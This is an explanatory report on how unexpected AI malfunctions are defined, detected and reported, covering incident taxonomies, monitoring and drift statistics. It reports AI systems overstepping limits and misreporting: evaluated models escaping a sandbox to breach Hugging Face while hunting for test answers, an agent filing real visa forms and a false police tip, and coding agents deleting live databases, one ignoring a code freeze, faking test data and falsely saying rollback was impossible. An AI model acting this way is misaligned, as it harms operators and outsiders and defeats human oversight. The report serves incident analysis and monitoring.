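# Unexpected malfunctions of AI systems: how failures are detected, escalated, reported and learned from

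## What an AI malfunction is and when it becomes a security matter

An AI malfunction is behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its developer or operator intended and that no attacker directed. The absence of an attacker is often the hardest part to establish. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent (a model with tools that can take actions by itself in pursuit of a goal) to manage its drug orders, and finds that the agent has cancelled several hundred of them overnight. The agent may be faulty, a member of staff may have given it a foolish or dishonest instruction, or an outsider may have broken into the hospital's network and be controlling it. The pharmacy sees the same cancelled orders in each case, but the hospital would need the supplier's engineers to deal with a fault, whereas it would need to cut off access and call the police if there were an intrusion. It has to start acting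 before it knows which of these happened.

Responding to an AI malfunction involves noticing it, judging how serious it is, stopping the system, finding the cause, telling the people affected, reporting to the authorities, and leaving a record that helps others avoid a repeat. The evidence on how this works in practice is recent and uneven. Several of the best-documented cases of 2026 arose while developers were training or testing models, so they need to be considered alongside failures of products in daily use, such as robotaxis and coding assistants.

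An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributes to harm or to a breach of the system's limits. Malfunctions and incidents only partly overlap. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public catalogue of AI harms, the database would usually leave out a chatbot malfunction that produced a wrong answer nobody relied on. Under the guide, a scam run with a deepfake tool is an incident even if the tool worked exactly as designed.

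A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one. The term "hazard" covers near misses and any standing circumstance, such as an unnoticed design flaw, that could plausibly lead to an incident.

### What gets counted

These are broad working definitions, and people who collect or regulate incidents draw the lines differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found definitions still divided: most policy bodies require actual harm, while other definitions also include near misses.

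The AI Incident Database belongs to the second group. It accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record public claims without judging them. To decide whether the AI system played an important part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

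*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes widely used policy standards. An event is an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, are hazards.

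At the end of August 2026, the OECD's public monitor of AI events logged a Waymo robotaxi that had narrowly missed a small child in a San Francisco crosswalk. The entry, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), classes the event as a hazard because nobody was harmed. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a narrowly avoided collision may qualify as a full incident, but only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a parent pulled the child back, the event is a near harm and belongs in the database, but if the car's own braking prevented the collision, a built-in safeguard worked as designed, and Atherton and McGregor would usually leave the event out. The same event can therefore be a hazard in one collection and either an incident or excluded in the other, depending on a detail that a short news report may well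 omit.

The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is also less clear than it looks. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and the toddler entry mentions distress, so another reader could have called it an incident. The label also shouldn't be taken as a considered ruling. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify events from news coverage, and when articles about the same event point to different labels, the most common one is used.

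The narrow definition is defensible because actual harm is easier to verify than a near miss, and a legal duty to report needs a trigger that people can verify. Statutes mostly use even narrower terms. But a count of incidents alone will miss events that gave a warning without hurting anyone.

### The AI system as source or as target

In October 2026 the US national standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for highly capable AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them.

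Their central term is the control incident. An agent causes one when it does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so undermines the limits its operator has set to keep it on its task or under human control. Those limits can take the form of written policies as well as technical safeguards. The limits may be explicit or implicit. A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The term is broader than the OECD's incident in that it covers an agent that breaks out of its assigned task and harms nobody. It also excludes some events that both the OECD and the AI Incident Database would count, such as a diagnostic program misreading scans and injuring patients, because the program takes no actions of its own.

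The agencies classify an event as a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and as a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or information is the target.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates the difference with a case from Anthropic's testing. Anthropic had asked a model to complete a mock-up of a US government form. The mock-up would not open, so the model used the real form on the State Department's public website instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. By that account there was no cybersecurity incident, but the agent had plainly gone outside its task. The agencies list other possible cases of this kind, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical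 machinery.

One event can also be both. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about an intrusion into its production systems. Its staff had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent run by an unknown attacker, and gone to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that models under internal evaluation had got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. The event was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose data was the target, and for OpenAI it was what the agencies would call a control incident three months later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,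 used the older term, calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any hostile party directed it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, as they do the actions of a model that somebody has deliberately tampered with. Instructed actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

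The distinction is sound, but it is hard for staff on duty to apply. The hospital has suffered an attack if its agent cancelled the orders because of a hidden line in a supplier's email, but a control incident if the agent misread its task. The visible behaviour is the same in both cases, and only an investigation can establish the cause, so any label given in the first hours has to be provisional.

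The agencies also define a near miss differently from the AI Incident Database. Their definition requires only that a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent, not that outside help prevented it. An operator's automatic shutdown that stops an agent at the last moment would therefore seem to qualify, whereas under the database's definition it would usually count as a safeguard working as intended.

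### Why a system that nobody attacked can be a security risk

An AI agent working inside a company may already have the access an intruder would need to wipe its database. In April 2026 a coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor, misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and deleted the production database and every backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The agent was a deployed product and no attacker was involved, but the damage was about what a saboteur would have wanted. Nine seconds is too short for a person to step in, so the damage such a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions. The agencies therefore advise giving an agent only the access its task needs.

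A malfunction can also harm people who never chose to use the system, as happened to Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. The tip went to a spam folder, and the AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1751, with law enforcement as the harmed party. Outsiders like these have no contract with the developer and no account manager to call. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations that run agents to give affected third parties a way to report what they see.

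Malfunctions can also hide attacks. Staff who have watched an agent misbehave for weeks may dismiss the one occasion when somebody else is directing it, because a successful prompt injection can look like one more error. This is more an inference than a finding, since in the well-documented confusion of 2026 people mistook a malfunction for an attack. Hugging Face took OpenAI's malfunction for the "agentic attacker" that its industry had been predicting, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. Both readings were sensible given the evidence that week, so the opposite mistake seems plausible too.

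A malfunction can also become a security matter because it repeats. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away. The company told regulators that the car had detected floodwater that might be impassable and had gone ahead at reduced speed. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the AI Incident Database, because the fault was not limited to that car. *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (OECD, 2026) describes how the company's cars also repeatedly failed to recognise closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California that spring. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a software fault is present in every copy until it is fixed. In that respect it resembles a vulnerability in any widely used program, and a hostile person who learned what triggers it could in principle trigger it on purpose.

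Incidents are also harder to count when a failure repeats. Waymo's recall filing documented 13 construction-zone events, and the AI Incident Database groups them in a single record. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

### The parties and the dates

Four roles recur in these cases. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. An affected party is a person or organisation that the system harms or intrudes on, whether or not they use it. An authority is a public body, such as a regulator or police force, that can receive reports, investigate or give orders.

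Real events seldom have a separate party for each role. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had built the model and Cursor had supplied the tool around it, while PocketOS was both the deployer and, along with its customers, an affected party. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and the police, normally an authority, were the affected party.

Five dates matter for judging how well anyone handled an event. The table sets them out for two cases that both arose in testing.

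| Date | What it marks | False tip in Philadelphia, 2026 | Intrusion at Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The malfunction begins | 18 July | Shortly before 16 July |
| Detection | Someone able to act discovers it | Late September, by Anthropic | Week of 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Attribution | It becomes clear whose system acted, and whether the cause was malfunction, misuse or attack | No separate public date; the developer found its own model's act | 21 July, when OpenAI named its models |
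| Notification | An affected party or authority hears of it | 7 October | By 16 July, to law enforcement |
| Publication | The public hears of it | 9 October | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

Anthropic notified Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip 81 days after it was sent, based on the tip's date in Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) and the notice's date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Hoefer reports that the police objected to a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, which combines two separate delays. The detection delay, from the start of a malfunction to its discovery, was about ten weeks. The notification delay, from discovery to telling the police, was a week or two. Faster notification would have helped a little,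 but most of the time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem.

The Hugging Face column shows that the dates can fall out of order. The first public account came out before the source had been identified, so it described an attack by unknown people. A police complaint had already been filed by the time the developer came forward.

The date on a public incident record may be any of the five dates. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day the harmful event occurred, and a publication date only as a last resort. Their record of Waymo's construction-zone failures is therefore dated 11 April 2026, the day of the earliest of the 13 events, although Waymo filed its recall report on 17 June and the record was created on 19 June. A chart of incidents by publication date would make the fault appear to have begun in June.

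## Kinds of malfunction and the signs each one gives

People quickly notice a loud failure, in which the system crashes, a service goes down or data disappears. In a silent failure, the system keeps running as usual while its output is wrong. When the wrong answers are plausible, it is much harder to tell when they began than to date a malfunction that deletes a database.

Most of the difficulty in detecting failures comes from silent ones, in which the program keeps running normally but gives wrong answers. Ordinary software monitoring misses these because it only checks whether a program is running, how fast it responds and whether it returns errors. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a malfunction, since a healthy prediction system also makes mistakes. Somebody has to compare many outputs with what actually happened, and that information may arrive late or never. Subasri, Krishnan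 and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* that when software predicts deaths in hospital, the true outcomes come in too slowly for staff to rely on a measured fall in accuracy as their warning.

### Models that do not fit their data

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example of a silent failure. The US health-records company Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

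Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet it sent alerts for nearly one in five of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that tests at other hospitals gave the first version values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

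Epic's definition of sepsis didn't match how hospitals used the model. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had set the start of the illness at the point when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals wanted a warning before then. When the Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A developer can easily miss this kind of fault, because a test that uses the same definitions as the model will give good results.

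A failure like this also has no obvious date. The AI Incident Database's *Epic Systems* page dates the incident to 1 August 2021, while OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021) is dated 21 June 2021. The poor predictions in the study go back to December 2018.

The 2021 result applies to the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They measured an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. They suggest the first version was weak partly because it used antibiotic orders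 as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

False alarms remain common even with the better model, mainly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 18 of every 1,000 patients studied had it. At the setting the researchers chose, the model flags about 11 of those 18 and roughly 40 of the 982 patients who don't have sepsis, so only about one in five flagged patients has it. The score for this setting ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

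Whether an alert counts as an error also depends on the definition of sepsis, so a hospital has to choose one before it can say that its model has malfunctioned. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at a Massachusetts health system without showing clinicians the scores. Of 198,494 encounters, 2,366 involved sepsis under one standard definition and 5,832 under another. The model's area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions.

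A model can also receive inputs unlike its training data. In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within a few weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. A jump in the alert rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is malfunctioning.

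Drift is a slower change, and its causes can be hard for ward staff to predict. Subasri and colleagues ran a decade of records from seven Toronto hospitals through a model that predicts death within two weeks. One hospital began ordering two blood tests less often, one for heart failure and one for clots, and the model's area under the curve for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive test for heart damage, and the researchers detected no shift in the data there.

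### Faults around the model and changes to it

Sometimes the fault is in the software that serves the model to users, not in the model itself. This software sends each request to a machine, gathers the data the model needs and returns the answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that looks up a shopper's past orders. When the order system limits the number of lookups, the agent sometimes gives generic advice instead, and the customer may never learn that a lookup failed. In 2025, serving faults at Anthropic similarly lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers without taking the service down. The usual sign is that quality drops for only some users, which makes early complaints easy to dismiss.

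An update can suddenly change how a system behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was easy to notice because the subject was so out of place. A change of tone, such as the flattery that followed an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, is harder to notice in any one conversation. The best clue is timing, since the new behaviour starts when the update does.

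### Agents that take destructive actions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which rules out any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and described itself as "panicking in response to empty queries".

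The deletion was obvious, but the agent's other failures were harder to notice. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he later recovered the data by hand. The text of confident false output like this gives no sign of the error, because a false statement reads just like a true one. Somebody has to check the claim against something outside the conversation, as Lemkin did when he attempted the recovery.

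The false message delayed that attempt. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion if he had known what he later learned. His experience is a small case of over-reliance, in which the person who is supposed to check a system's output accepts it without checking. Over-reliance is difficult to see from outside because the check still appears to be happening. If a reviewer approves nearly everything an agent proposes, the reviewer may have stopped looking, or the agent may be right nearly every time.

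Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The new separation suggests that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent with no technical barrier to enforce it.

Similar failures continued in 2026 with much stronger models. At PocketOS, an AI agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway's system let the same call wipe the backups too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed systemic failures at two vendors. The loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's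 *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, though full reconstruction would take weeks.

In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The agent reported the mistake itself, a very early sign of failure, but the Replit case shows that operators can't count on this. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's coming season, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had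 access to the production server.

The evidence for these cases is patchy. The Replit and PocketOS accounts rest heavily on the customers' own posts, and an agent's "confession" is generated text that may not describe what led to the action. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in a high number. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents finished safely.

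When an agent takes an uninstructed action on someone else's system, its operator may also see no sign of it, because nothing breaks on the operator's side. This happened when Anthropic's models acted on public websites.

Failures can also emerge between several programs that each work as designed. A well-known example from 2011 involved simple pricing software, not AI agents. Two booksellers on Amazon each set the price of the biology text *The Making of a Fly* from the other's price. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out at the time that one seller always charged 0.9983 times the second seller's price, and the second always charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached roughly $23.7 million. Each program's log would have shown a rule correctly applied, so the fault was visible only in the combined result. Such a loop would probably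 be harder to reconstruct with AI agents that pass messages in ordinary language. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems agents now use may not keep enough of a record for investigators.

### Sorting malfunctions by cause and by harm

The public databases sort incidents by cause or by harm. For causes, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) records what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical faults probably led to the failure. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the taxonomy separates what is known from what is only potential or likely. Outsiders can nearly always tell what a system was for, but they usually have to infer what went wrong inside it. A coarser causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether the main cause was a human or an AI system, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether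 it came before or after deployment.

One harm scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, and 24 subdomains.

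The Replit deletion has only MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, which software assigned. Its causal labels are "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". These are fair, but they would fit the PocketOS deletion or a robotaxi in a flooded road equally well. They also leave out the human part, which is that Replit's set-up let an agent working in development reach a live database. GMF allows more detail. An editor could enter software development as the goal and a language model with tools as the method, and list possible reasons the model ignored the freeze as "potential" causes.

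Under CSET's scheme the deletion would presumably count as a tangible harm that has occurred. That label leaves out the freeze, the fake data and the false message about rollback, which are the details another company would most want to know. A harm label can also be wrong about the harm, as when OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for its classification, although Lemkin got the data back. MIT's domain taxonomy, which Sidhu and colleagues class as harm-oriented, labels the case "lack of capability or robustness", which describes a type of failure but doesn't record any loss.

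Sidhu and colleagues see no problem in using several schemes at once, since they answer different questions. They worry more about categories going out of date, because a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents with CSET labels, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme covered the whole database. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from totals such as the database's 261 incidents under system safety, failures and limitations, against 283 under malicious actors and misuse. Silent failures are probably undercounted, because somebody has to discover them and make them public before they can be included.

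The last two columns of the table below generalise from a small number of cases.

| Kind of malfunction | Typical sign | Who tends to see it first | What people mistake it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | Alert or error rates jump when the people or conditions change | Front-line staff | A real surge in cases |
| Drift | Accuracy slips, often for one group only | Analysts who compare predictions with outcomes | Normal variation |
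| Gap between development and use | Good results in the developer's tests, poor results on site | Independent or local researchers | Poor use of the tool by staff |
| Fault in the serving software | Quality drops for some users or at some times | Users | The model's ordinary unevenness |
| Changed behaviour after an update | New behaviour that starts with a release | Regular users | A deliberate product change |
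| Confident false output | A claim fails when somebody checks it elsewhere | The person who acts on it | A correct answer |
| Uninstructed or destructive action by an agent | Missing data, unexplained commands or a complaint from outside | The operator or an affected third party | An attack or a staff error |
| Failure between several agents | Runaway totals or loops while each log looks normal | Whoever sees the combined result | A fault in one agent |
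| Over-reliance by the human checker | Very fast approvals and almost no rejections | An investigator, after harm has occurred | Proof that the system is reliable |

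## Detecting malfunctions in a running system

An organisation that runs an AI system can learn of a malfunction in about six ways. Infrastructure alarms go off when machines fail or slow down. Automatic checks screen the model's inputs and outputs. Other programs search the logs hours or days later, and staff read a sample of the system's work. Users complain, and sometimes an outsider, such as a researcher or another company, finds the problem first. Each method misses some malfunctions, and most can miss a silent failure for weeks.

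There is little settled practice for monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds, covering whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is steady, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. The report lists gaps and obstacles for each kind but doesn't recommend methods. Experts at the workshops were still asking who should do the monitoring and how often. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the evidence predates most of the agent failures of the past eighteen months.

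### Alarms on the infrastructure

The oldest layer of monitoring tracks numbers that any online service produces, such as response times and error counts. One Microsoft monitor, for example, opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Alarms like this are good at catching failures that show up in these numbers but miss those that don't.

The best figures on how much these alarms miss come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's internal incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers compared hundreds of thousands of tickets about generative AI services, such as the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models, with an equal number about other cloud services. They also read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand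 to study symptoms and causes. The paper omits the exact counts because of company policy.

People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. For other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference partly to immaturity, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The AI services also had less varied monitors, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for the other services.

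The 38.3% of incidents found by people include those found by Microsoft's own engineers, so customers found only some of them. An "incident" here is a service ticket, which needn't involve harm to anyone. About half of the severe incidents were slow or failing services and another 36% were failed deployments, the obvious kinds of failure that monitors detect best. Only 14.5% were invalid outputs, which users often found. Because a ticket exists only if a person or a monitor noticed the problem, monitors probably missed more than 38.3% of all malfunctions.

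*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for running AI models. Automatic alerts came before any customer report in 115 of them, or 74%. This figure is not very comparable with the 62% in the earlier study, because the sample leaves out less severe incidents. About three-quarters of the incidents produced a plain server error, and only about five involved invalid output. The detection gaps were in services with little traffic, where a few failures are easy to overlook, and in alarms with thresholds that were too loose.

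### Checks on what the model reads and writes

Developers therefore add checks on content. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screen each input and output as it passes. Slower classifiers, which use more computation, re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically review the pooled logs. The later checks have more context and can find patterns across many sessions, but they run after the system has acted. At PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database in nine seconds, a nightly log review could have explained the loss but not prevented it. In large systems the logs are also scattered across many machines, which Rao and colleagues list as a main obstacle to this kind of review.

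An output check finds what its designers thought to look for, such as banned content or broken code, but misses plausible wrong answers. Chen and colleagues list three ways to catch invalid answers: asking the model to judge its own answers, training a second model on examples that people have labelled, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. They consider none of these both cheap and fully effective.

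The checks can malfunction too. The content filter was at fault in 3.8% of Microsoft's severe incidents, either letting harmful text through or blocking harmless requests. NIST, NSA and CISA treat testing the monitors as a key practice, separate from monitoring.

Nobody knows the right answer to most live requests, so operators may track a substitute for accuracy, such as how coherent the replies are, which can be badly misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes replayed sessions in which models became less accurate once they had to work from a long conversation. Two automatic quality scores rose as accuracy fell. The failing model's replies had become more alike, and each one still read smoothly. An alarm for falling scores would have missed the failure, and an alarm for any change would not have shown whether the model had got better or worse.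 The models were small and old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

When failures are rare, even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people use a system a million times a day and 10 of those uses go wrong. A check that catches 90% of failures will flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good uses, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff will have to review about 112 alerts for each real failure they find.

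If a second check on the 1,009 flagged cases keeps 90% of the real failures and clears 95% of the false alarms, about 8 real failures and 50 false alarms remain, which a small team could read in a day. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but checks that run on similar models will probably make some of the same ones.

"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of good uses that trigger an alarm or the share of alarms that are wrong, and confusing the two makes a monitor look far better than it is. In the example above, the first rate is 0.1% and the second is 99%. Chen and colleagues report the second rate for Microsoft, where 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, against 3.8% for other services. Microsoft's rates are probably so much lower than 99% because many of its monitors track aggregate measures, such as an hourly failure rate,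 instead of judging single answers.

A correct alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting.

### Reading a sample

Staff can also read a random sample of the system's work, which is the most direct way to find wrong answers that automatic checks miss. However, finding rare failures this way requires a large sample. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance that a sample of n uses contains no failures is (1 − 1/10,000)^n. Staff would therefore need to sample about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

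Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, a team needs to review about 3/p uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a team reads 1,000 conversations and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service with a million uses a day could still have about 3,000 failures daily.

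At a minute each, 30,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work. The figure of 30,000 assumes that reviewers recognise every failure, and it doubles to 60,000 if they spot only half. A targeted sample, such as every session in which an agent deleted a file, needs far fewer reviews, but it only works for failures that somebody anticipated.

### Catching a slow decline

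When a system drifts, no single day looks bad enough to prove anything. The cumulative-sum test deals with this by adding up small daily excesses until they are too large to put down to chance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page and applies it to language models. In the simplest version, the data follow one pattern until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The operator wants an alarm soon after the change, but also wants few false ones. The test keeps a running total, S:

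S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the error rate on day t, m is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S, starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later bad one. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

For example, a system might have a normal error rate of 2%, an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and a threshold of 4 points. On a normal day the calculation gives 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so S stays at zero. If the error rate rises to 3% and stays there, each day adds 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. S reaches 4 after 8 days and passes the threshold on the ninth. An alarm that went off only when the daily rate passed 4% would probably not go off. The table shows the delay for other error rates, ignoring random variation.

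| New error rate | Added to S each day | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | Possibly never |
| 3% | 0.5 points | About 8 days |
| 4% | 1.5 points | About 3 days |
| 6% | 3.5 points | About 2 days |

Lowering the threshold to 2 points would halve the 8-day delay but cause more false alarms. The increase depends on how many answers staff can check. With 1,000 checked answers a day, the measured error rate typically varies by about 0.4 points by chance, and the original settings would almost never produce a false alarm. With 100 a day, it varies by about 1.4 points, and the same settings would produce a false alarm every month or two. A small clinic therefore can't monitor its model as closely as a large online service can, even with the same test.

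The test also needs correct answers to compare with, and Rao and colleagues found that these are often late, costly or missing. An operator can run the test on the inputs instead. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect decline in medical systems, describes a study that used the test this way to track how far new recordings differed from old ones in two sets of COVID-19 audio. An alarm from the inputs, like the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the system is malfunctioning.

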